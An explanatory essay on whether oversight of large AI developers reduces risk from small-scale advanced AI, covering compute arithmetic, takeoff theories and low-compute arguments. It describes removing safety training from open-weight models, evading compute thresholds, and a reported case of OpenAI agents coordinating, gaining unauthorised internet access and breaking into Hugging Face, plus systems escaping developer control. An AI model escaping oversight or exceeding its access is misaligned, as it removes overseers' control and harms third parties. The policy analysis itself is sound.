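# Does overseeing large AI developers reduce the risk from small-scale advanced AI?

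## What is being asked, and the background it needs

Most rules and proposals for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) apply to a handful of companies that build AI models with more computing power than almost anyone else can afford. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called large developers or frontier developers. This focus makes sense because the most capable models have tended to come from the largest computing budgets. But a dangerous system might also be small, meaning that a small group could build or run it on hardware too modest to attract officials' attention. The question is whether overseeing large developers would reduce the risk from such a small-scale system.

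### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (each a word or part of a word), compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Running the finished model, called inference, computes an output without changing the parameters.

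Compute is the computing power that either activity uses. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

Training a model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, an approximation that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses, counting only the parameters active for that token. Running it takes about two. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta planned to use 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and trained it on up to 16,384 H100s, the data-centre chip that NVIDIA then sold for such work. A 1,000-token answer from the model takes around 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or a couple of seconds of arithmetic on one of those chips. The planned training compute would be enough for more than forty billion such answers.

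The number of chips needed to run one copy of a model depends more on memory than on arithmetic. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so eleven can hold the model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that running one copy of a frontier model takes "perhaps only a few dozen chips".

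That comparison is between one training run and one copy. Serving a billion users takes much more compute than running one copy. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its products. Extra compute at run time also makes a model more capable, because the model can reason for longer or produce many answers from which a program picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that this sometimes takes as much compute as a small training run. So a group with a few dozen chips may be able to run a copy of a model without getting everything out of it that its developer can.

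### Why large developers are the easier target

Sastry and colleagues made the fullest case for governing AI through compute. They begin by arguing that the other ingredients of AI are hard to control, because anyone can copy an algorithm, a dataset or a trained model at almost no cost. As an example, they cite the United States government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, so whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and a regulator can count them.

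A large number of AI chips in one place is also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars. Very few firms make the chips. TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML makes, and NVIDIA held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

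Frontier developers don't always own the chips they train on, though. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, and Epoch AI judged in 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. A regulator who inspects five developers therefore misses others with enough chips for a large training run. To inspect them all, the regulator would have to go through the chip owners.

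Sastry and colleagues want to oversee AI at the training stage rather than regulate its use, as governments do with most products. They argue that individual copies run on so little compute that nobody could reliably find them, and that thieves and foreign states would ignore rules on use anyway. But overseeing training helps with small-scale use only where the small system is derived from a large one. For models that need little compute from the start, they concede that other policies will be needed, and they recommend leaving consumer-scale hardware out of compute governance altogether, mainly to protect privacy and civil liberties.

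Several of the nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI, a company that such rules would cover. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raise the point themselves in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer work, and call suspicion of bias "healthy". Outsiders can at least check the claims about chips and factories.

### What a large training run would take on small hardware

How much overseeing large developers reduces the risk from small-scale AI depends on how hard it is for a small group to do what a large developer does, and simple arithmetic gives a good idea of the difficulty. Epoch AI notes that the European Union's AI Act uses a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models posing "systemic risks". One H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of that size needs 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or roughly seven million chip-hours. That takes about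 a month with 10,000 chips and a century with eight, the number in a single server. A good gaming card performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second and would need some 3,000 years.

| Hardware | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 29 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 8 H100s | 99 years | 1 year | 4 days |
| 1 gaming card | 3,200 years | 32 years | 4 months |

The speed assumed for the H100 comes from actual training runs. Meta's engineers got 400 trillion operations a second out of each chip with 16,384 of them working together, 41% of the rated peak. Smaller clusters can do better, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how to filter training data, records 558 trillion per chip for training on 128 H100s. A newer chip is not necessarily faster in practice. NVIDIA's B300 has a rated peak more than twice the H100's, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21%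 of that peak, or about 470 trillion. The speed assumed for the gaming card, the RTX 4090, comes from *LLMQ* (2025), in which Schultheis and Alistarh report reaching 59% to 81% of its peak of 165 trillion with software they wrote for training on consumer hardware.

The table also assumes 16-bit arithmetic and hardware that never stops. Meta's run lost up to a tenth of its time to interruptions, which would add about three days to the month. NVIDIA rates the H100's peak speed twice as high for 8-bit numbers, though Schultheis and Alistarh gained only about 50% with the larger models they trained on gaming cards. Adjustments of this size would not make a century-long training run practical.

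Memory puts the small machine at a greater disadvantage than the table suggests. Even with software designed to save memory, one RTX 4090 could train models of at most about 14 billion parameters, so it could not carry out the 3,200-year run at all. On paper, 40,000 of these cards match 10,000 H100s, but they are not equivalent to a data centre because large-scale training requires constant data exchange, and they exchange data at 64 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for H100s. Sastry and colleagues considered massively decentralised training infeasible in 2024, but saw no basic fact that ruled it out.

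The table is more worrying for a regulator when read from left to right. Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If it cuts that compute by a factor of a hundred, eight chips can do in a year what used to take them a century. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, who first proposed regulating frontier models, acknowledged this weakness in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They listed the continued need for large amounts of resources among the open assumptions behind their regime, and wrote that if millions of actors could build such models, more effort might have to go into regulating use and protecting against dangerous uses.

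### Three routes to a small-scale system

A small group could obtain a dangerous system through independent invention, cheap replication or reuse. These routes rely on large developers to different degrees, so overseeing those developers could affect some routes more than others.

Independent invention means finding a new method that needs little compute from the start. The Tiny Recursive Model, introduced in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), is a modest example. It is a network of seven million parameters, trained to solve ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. It repeatedly revises its own draft answer. It scored 45% on the first version of the test and 8% on the harder second version, more than most large language models of its day, with less than 0.01% of their parameters. Training took a little over 48 hours on four H100s, according to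 *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). At the rate assumed above, that is about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/30,000 of 10²⁵. A later model in the same line, described in *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026), needed eight gaming cards for five days. These networks only solve puzzles, so they are evidence that a new method can let a small model outperform much larger ones on a narrow task, but not that it can do so in general.

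Narrow models can still be harmful, however. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took under 10²³ FLOP to train, and Sastry and colleagues worry about successors that could help someone identify new pathogens. Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models by definition from the regime they propose, because they think more targeted rules suit such models better.

In cheap replication, better methods and chips let a small group train a model that once took a large developer. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, using 32 of Google's chips for a week. In January 2026, the researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), trained a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests. The run took three hours on eight H100s and cost about $73. Only part of that 600-fold saving comes from algorithmic progress, because the price of an hour on a chip fell from $8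 to about $3 and the newer chip does far more in that hour. GPT-2 was also seven years old by then. At $3 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would still cost about $21 million, and if a group rented the chips, the company supplying them could notice.

In reuse, a small group avoids the expense of training a model from scratch by running, adapting, copying from or stealing one that a large developer has already trained. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who used $200 and one graphics chip to train away the safety features of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat, after which it complied with the vast majority of their harmful requests. Reuse can also add skills. Schultheis and Alistarh gave a small Llama 2 model further training on school mathematics problems, and its score without worked examples rose from 6% to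 about 36%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that such further training typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run.

### What oversight could do to a small system

"Reducing the risk" could mean preventing a small-scale advanced AI system, delaying it, or giving warning of it. Oversight of large developers might do any of these, or it might only move the work elsewhere.

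To prevent a small group from building or running advanced AI, oversight has to remove something the group needs. Reuse depends on the trained model. If a regulator keeps a large developer from releasing a dangerous model, and the developer keeps thieves out, no small group can run it. Once the model's parameters are public, it is too late to withhold them. Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted them on several websites within a week. An independent inventor doesn't need anyone else's model, so regulators have nothing comparable to withhold. Someone attempting cheap replication is in between, because they need published methods and affordable chips but not the original parameters.

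Oversight can more realistically delay cheap replication than prevent it. If a large developer publishes less or trains its next model later, imitators have less to copy. The value of that delay depends on how others use the time. Sastry and colleagues expect that many risky capabilities will eventually come within reach of "ungovernable" compute, and conclude that society must use governable compute to develop defences before then. They also mention that scrutiny of training runs above a certain size works against this delay, because it gives researchers a reason to look for methods that stay below that size. They think this adds little, since anyone with a fixed stock of chips already wants to get more out of them.

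Overseeing large developers can give warning of a dangerous capability even if it doesn't stop the capability from spreading. As long as larger training runs keep producing more capable models, a dangerous capability should appear first at a large developer, where evaluators can find it before small groups have it. The warning time is the lag between a capability's appearance in the best closed models and its appearance in open or small ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the lag for open-weight models at about four months since January 2026, which may be long enough to patch software but is hardly long enough to pass a law. If a small group develops a capability independently, there may be no warning, because larger models may not have shown it first.

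Regulators want to avoid pushing AI development elsewhere. Anderljung and colleagues feared that strict rules could drive companies to countries with laxer ones. They suggested applying a country's rules to any model people there can use, since companies want customers there. This gives a business some reason to comply, but not a group that wants no customers. Buyers have already responded to export controls on chips by smuggling them, buying chips just outside the controls and renting computers abroad. A developer facing a compute threshold could likewise shrink its training run to stay below it. The regulator would then have fewer large projects to inspect, and the danger may be no smaller.

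## Theories of takeoff and whom each says to watch

Watching large developers gives useful warning only if AI becomes dangerous at a large developer, and slowly enough for someone to react. Both conditions depend on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Researchers have argued about takeoff, mostly about its speed, since the 1960s. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical precedents, takes its categories from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014): a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A takeoff's speed does not determine its scale, since one could be over in months and still need the largest data centres in the world. Writers on the subject have nevertheless tended to associate fast takeoffs with small projects and slow ones with the economy at large.

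### Good's expensive machine

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of an intelligence explosion its lasting form. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he began with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much, but one with the potential of a Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the baby. People could educate that machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Science would then advance faster than ever before.

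*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. It argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design even better ones.

Good did not expect the first such machine to be cheap. In 1962 he estimated its cost by starting from the human cortex's ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches, though he allowed that fast electronics might make the estimate too high. By 1965 he thought the machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, he judged that it would probably have to be "ultraparallel" even if computers pulsed a million times faster than the brain. He also considered what would happen if the first two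 machines appeared in America and Russia, and he wanted there eventually to be only one, under United Nations control.

A regulator who followed Good would therefore watch governments and anyone else who could pay for such a machine. But his argument doesn't imply that later machines would stay expensive. The second machine is designed to be more economical, so an intelligence explosion that starts on expensive hardware could produce designs that a small group can afford to copy.

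### One small project or many traders

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought an intelligence explosion could start in a small project. He debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. Much of the dispute was about whether AI would develop the way economies do.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, a small team finds a workable design for general intelligence and runs it on modest hardware. The system can inspect and rewrite its own program, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. If an improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, the process accelerates, and if it leads to fewer, the process dies out. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, where a tiny change in the average number of neutrons each fission passes on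 determines whether the reaction grows or fades. Once the system outgrows its machine, it can pay for or break into more computers over the internet.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the issue as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligent a system becomes when it puts computing power, faster computers or better algorithms into improving itself. He drew on the evolution of human ancestors, the growth of chip performance and the progress of chess programs, and acknowledged that people interpret this evidence differently. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns so that historical evidence could count against it, but he didn't claim to have settled the dispute.

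Hanson replied that general ability consists of very many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which many people discover in many places. One team can find only a small share of them, so it does better by selling what it finds and buying the rest than by building everything itself. Farming and industry both raised the growth rate of the whole economy enormously, yet no single farm or factory took over the world, because the new methods spread. Hanson also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart's group did important work, but it didn't outpace the rest of the world.

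Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about whether improvements to one AI would work in another. Yudkowsky doubted that they would, and thought a team whose system was improving daily would have little reason to trade. Hanson expected developers with common standards to overtake those who worked alone.

So far, improvements have spread much as Hanson expected, with open-weight models only about four months behind the best closed ones. Today's large training runs are also evidence against the modest hardware in Yudkowsky's scenario. But the leading systems are general learners rather than collections of purpose-built tools, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better than Hanson's. The record of the past few years doesn't rule out a new method that works differently.

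The two theories weaken the case for overseeing large developers about equally. If Yudkowsky is right, anyone could be running the dangerous project, and its system may look unimpressive until shortly before nobody can stop it. Hanson's theory implies years of warning, but also that progress has so many sources that controlling a few companies would do little to slow it.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

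rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply all the effort. As the system becomes more capable, it supplies some of the effort itself, and at a point Bostrom calls the crossover, it supplies most of it. From then on, every gain in the system's intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain.

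Suppose that after the crossover the effort is proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows even faster. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the added effort and the system improves by the same amount each month, so self-improvement alone does not guarantee an explosion.

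The ratio does not specify how large the project must be. A large developer has more researchers and compute, and so more optimization power. A small group could come first only if recalcitrance were very low, for instance if only one insight was missing. Bostrom thought decades of work by the whole field might come before a last step by one person or a small group, and he could not rule out a lone hacker. He also noted that if plenty of hardware already existed when the missing software arrived, the new system could expand onto it at once.

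Bostrom linked the speed of takeoff more firmly to the number of projects than to their size. If takeoff lasts days, the first project will probably finish before a second one starts, whereas if it lasts decades, several projects will be in progress together. In his theory, a fast takeoff makes a single winner likely, but that winner could have ten computers or a million. The sign for a regulator to look for is a system that does much of its own design work.

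### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined takeoff by both speed and scale. He described a fast takeoff as a breakthrough within a small group and a slow one as a continuous acceleration across the economy or a large firm. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely because a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the full version, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would still be immensely useful, so he argued that it would transform the economy before the full version arrived.

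Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes 23 years. Christiano expected very powerful AI to raise growth to something like 50% a year, and incredibly powerful AI to raise it to 100% years later.

Yudkowsky disputed this in a written exchange with Christiano in 2021, arguing that weaker systems might not change the economy much before a far stronger one appeared. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano agreed that this was the source of the disagreement, which he thought was mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. He was not certain of his own view, and in the 2021 exchange he put the chance that the one-year doubling would come first at about 30% and the chance of something like Yudkowsky's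 more extreme scenario at 10–20%.

A slow takeoff could give observers less time than the name suggests. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a simple case in which AI can fully replace human labour and AI's output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. Four years before that doubling starts, AI produces only about an eightieth of what people do. With a little growth in human output, the economy doubles over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. Anyone who waited for AI to show up clearly in economic statistics would have lost most of those four years.

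World output is also the wrong thing to measure if a developer keeps its best system to itself. That system could become too powerful for anyone to control before the developer sold enough of its work to have a visible effect on economic statistics.

Christiano's argument offers some reassurance about independent invention. If progress is continuous, a small group with a new method should at first be only slightly ahead of everyone else, and defenders will already be using capable AI. A regulator would then do best to watch the leading developers and the businesses that use their systems, because new capabilities would appear there first.

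### Compute and the three loops

Tom Davidson modeled takeoff in terms of compute in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The central quantity is effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the quality of the algorithms. If a new method halves the FLOP needed for a given result, each FLOP provides twice as much effective compute.

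The model first estimates the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do all the tasks, and the smaller amount needed for one that can do 20% of them. It then projects how quickly developers will cross that gap as spending rises and chips and algorithms improve. Progress speeds up once AI can do some of the research. If, for example, the gap were a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grew tenfold a year, takeoff would last four years, or less if AI research accelerated along the way.

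Davidson's own forecast, which he called very much in flux, assumed that general AI would arrive by 2100. He gave a 10% chance that going from 20% to 100% would take less than three months, a 25% chance of less than a year, and a 50% chance of less than three years. He considered the faster cases possible partly because he expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy.

Under this model, it is hard for a small group to take the lead. Someone with eight H100s would need methods 1,250 times as efficient to match a cluster of 10,000, and would have to keep those methods from the cluster's owner. The model therefore supports watching the largest training runs. But this result depends partly on the assumption that every AI system fits on a single scale of effective compute. A new method that worked well with little compute but gained little from more would not fit on that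 scale.

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) divide the feedback from AI to AI research into three loops: AI improves software, designs better chips, and helps to produce more chips. The software loop is the quickest because its only delay is the time it takes to train a new model, while the chip-production loop has to wait for new factories. They also think software is likely to be automated first and chip production last.

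If the software loop is strong enough alone, the result is a software explosion. If it also needs better chips, the result is an AI-technology explosion. If it needs both better chips and more chip production, the result is a full-stack explosion. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many countries and industries.

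The slower loops also matter for cheap replication. Better and more plentiful chips would eventually give small groups access to large amounts of compute, but a regulator could see the factories being built beforehand, whereas there would be no such sign of a software explosion.

The table lists what each theory implies for oversight. The last column is mostly inference, since few of these writers were trying to advise regulators.

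| Theory | Actors | Compute at the start | Warning | Whom to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's explosion | A few states | Very large | The building of a costly machine | Governments and others who could pay |
| Yudkowsky's small project | One team | Modest | Little or none | Anyone with the right idea |
| Hanson's trading economy | Very many | Spread widely | Years | The whole industry |
| Bostrom's ratio | One if fast, several if slow | Open | Depends on recalcitrance | Projects whose systems do their own design |
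| Christiano's continuous takeoff | Many | Mostly large | Years, if AI is on sale | Leading developers and their customers |
| Davidson's compute model | A few leaders | The largest available | About three years, as a median | The largest training runs |
| Software explosion | One company or country | What a leading developer already has | Months, mostly out of sight | Research inside leading developers |
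| AI-technology explosion | Developers and chip designers | Large and improving | Longer | Chip designers as well |
| Full-stack explosion | Many countries and industries | Large and growing | Longest | Chip factories as well |

### A fast takeoff in a large data centre

A software explosion would be as fast as the takeoff Yudkowsky expected, but at a larger scale. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how it would work in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Once AI systems are good enough to do AI research, a developer can run them as a very large research staff. This staff produces better or cheaper systems, which amount to a still larger staff, and the loop can continue without new chips.

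Its starting point is large, however. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models produced around 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more compute to run than current systems do.

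Sixteen H100s can hold a model the size of the largest Llama 3. By the same division, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, they could process about 700 million tokens a day, the work of some 1,400 researchers. The real number would be lower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory when they generate text. Even so, a small group that stole an expert-level model of this size might have the equivalent of hundreds of researchers. The developer would have perhaps 15,000 or more times as many.

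Those researchers would also need compute for experiments, and the small group would have very little to spare. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. If useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, a shortage of compute could stop even a large developer's explosion. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, the explosion is more likely, and a thief is better placed too. They list three other things that could slow the loop: diminishing returns to research, tasks that AI can't do, and steps that take time, such as long training runs.

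Developers have already begun to automate their research. Chan and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Developers use new systems internally before releasing them, so the gap between a developer's private systems and everything else could grow even if released open models stayed four months behind released closed ones. An outsider who tested only released products would miss that growing gap.

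For this reason, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how far they have automated research and how fast their methods are improving. They think the strictest duties suit companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed some threshold of that ability. The threshold could in principle cover a company with little compute, but a regulator would have to know that the company existed. Two co-authors, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, work for companies that the rules would cover.

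The proposals also include testing such systems on isolated networks, so that neither people nor the systems themselves can take the parameters out. The worry about the systems themselves is realistic. In 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on security tests coordinated with one another, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their developer's control. Reuse would then not require a person to steal the parameters.

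### What researchers now expect

Much of the relevant knowledge is inside a few companies, so the opinions of people who work there are of interest. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven from frontier developers, four former employees of such companies, and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

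Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as the difficulty of recognising a really new idea. To explain the disagreement, people at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail, while sceptics pointed out that the companies need to impress investors.

Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected developers to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release such models. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected increasing internal use, which is hard to reconcile with that count. The most common reason for expecting internal use was competitive advantage, followed by limited compute, since developers can't use the same chips to serve customers and do research at the same time. Those who expected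 release thought companies would need the revenue. Three participants doubted that developers could keep an advantage secret for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and others make the same discoveries. Participants were divided over fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers, but almost all supported more transparency.

Field and colleagues used a non-random sample. They invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through recommendations and the authors' professional contacts. One author developed the categories alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the participants' positions for the main comparisons. The interviews are therefore useful for their arguments but give poor estimates of how common each view is. None of the fourteen core questions asked whether a small group could start an explosion.

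The disagreement was still wide a year later. In a discussion that Patel (2026) published in November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, put the chance above 50%. Erdil traced the difference to the software loop. He doubted that AI systems with a fixed stock of compute and roughly fixed data could keep improving their successors through many orders of magnitude. Both thought the danger was serious enough to need a plan.

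In an interview earlier the same month (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. His 2018 case for a "slow" takeoff was about the continuity of progress, so it is compatible with powerful AI arriving soon. His immediate worry was that if a developer built a very powerful system and delayed its release for safety, the system or the methods behind it might leak or be stolen. He wanted developers to pause algorithmic progress until they could secure both. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke for himself.

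Such forecasts can change quickly. Over about three months, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, went from expecting superintelligence in "the better part of a decade" at the earliest to expecting it by 2030. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, but *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he earlier expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform economic growth. Erdil's two forecasts are of slightly different events, but the shift is large. Forecasts that change this much are a weak basis for deciding when rules must be ready.

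The reasons behind the forecasts are more useful than the numbers. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how far a developer's AI could improve on the compute it already has, and a regulator could investigate this by collecting data from developers. Their disagreement has little bearing on independent invention, because it concerns research on an existing pool of compute. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects a different kind of AI to need very little compute, thinks the danger could start outside the large developers.

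## The argument that powerful AI will need little compute

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that a small group will build superintelligence on a handful of chips, with almost no warning. He studies how to make AI safe if it learns the way the human brain does, and he does not expect large language models ever to become superintelligent. He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance assume these models will. Because he expects the small group to invent superintelligence independently, overseeing large developers would do little about the main danger if he is right.

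### From the brain to a basement

Byrnes regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is rather small. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without having evolved to do any of them. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about the cortex and none has led to a useful AI system, so he concludes that nobody has found the core yet. He also thinks language models lack this core and that enormous amounts of compute and engineering make up for it.

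The brain proves that a learning algorithm with these abilities exists, but it is weaker evidence that language models are missing something. One commenter on the post cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter added that several newer network designs match the Transformer, the design behind most language models, without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another commenter replied that all these designs may share a limitation that the brain doesn't have. It is hard to tell who is right without a working theory of the cortex.

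Byrnes's next premise is that training will also take little compute. He guesses that human-level AI will need about one gaming graphics card to run at human speed, and that one card will also be enough to train it from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. He thinks researchers would in practice use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks.

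He also expects that getting from a system that looks irrelevant to superintelligence will take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, compared with millions in the *AI 2027* scenario. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so by the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't, it would already have nearly everything it needed to go further. Its developers could then make it larger and faster and run many copies. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human was hard, but making it far better than that took little extra work.

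Byrnes expects this last stage to take between zero and two years of elapsed time, and thinks a single training run might cover all of it. The developers probably wouldn't sell an early version, because they wouldn't need revenue to fund such cheap research and their engineers would have more important work to do. If so, the economic signs that Christiano expects would never appear.

Once the method was known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence. Byrnes thinks governments would be better off knowing where all the giant data centres are and what code they run, but "only marginally". He thinks regulation of the researchers who experiment with toy models and post the results online is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

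His doubts about monitoring data centres depend on his estimate that training will need little compute. If the new method needed 10,000 chips, takeoff could be just as fast, but a regulator would know which data centres to monitor. His claim that little research remains explains only why there would be so little time to react. The estimate of training compute is therefore the most important premise to examine when deciding whom to oversee.

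### Estimating the brain's compute

*Foom & Doom 1* does not defend the figure of one gaming card. For that, it refers to an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), in which Byrnes starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith's "mechanistic method" counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons, and multiplies them by the arithmetic needed to reproduce the effect of each one:

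compute per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

Carlsmith estimates that the human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and that processing each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the low values gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and the high values give 10¹⁷. The high estimate is 10,000 times the low one, which is the difference between one gaming card and a large data centre.

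Byrnes chooses values near the bottom of the range. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is the better count and one FLOP per signal is enough, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He also expects AI to need much less compute, perhaps 100 times less, if engineers understand the brain's algorithm and write it directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons. He admits that he doesn't justify this factor, but his examples make some reduction plausible. For instance, a laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but would take far longer if it simulated every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes therefore treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a generous upper bound. An RTX 4090 can do about that much, and he gave a 75% chance that one such card could run human-level AI.

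The median forecast on the site Metaculus was then much higher, at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 3,600 of those cards. Byrnes's own estimate also assumed three years of work on efficiency after the method became widely known. In the 2025 argument, superintelligence arrives within two years of the method first looking relevant. He reconciles the two by supposing that researchers would find most of the easy efficiency gains while the method still looked irrelevant, but this is another guess.

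All these numbers are for running a brain-like system. To estimate the compute needed to train one, Byrnes points out that bringing up a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about twenty times the compute of one year of that engineer's work. For language models, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the same ratio might be several hundred million. Byrnes cannot fully explain the difference but attributes it mostly to different algorithms.

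The table works out the consequences, taking "several hundred million" as 300 million and using the same H100 speed as before.

| Assumption | Training FLOP | Time on ten H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Brain at 10¹³ FLOP per second for 20 years | 6 × 10²¹ | 18 days |
| A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute | 2 × 10²² | 2 months |
| Brain at 10¹⁴ for 20 years | 6 × 10²² | 6 months |
| Brain at 10¹⁷ for 20 years | 6 × 10²⁵ | 500 years |
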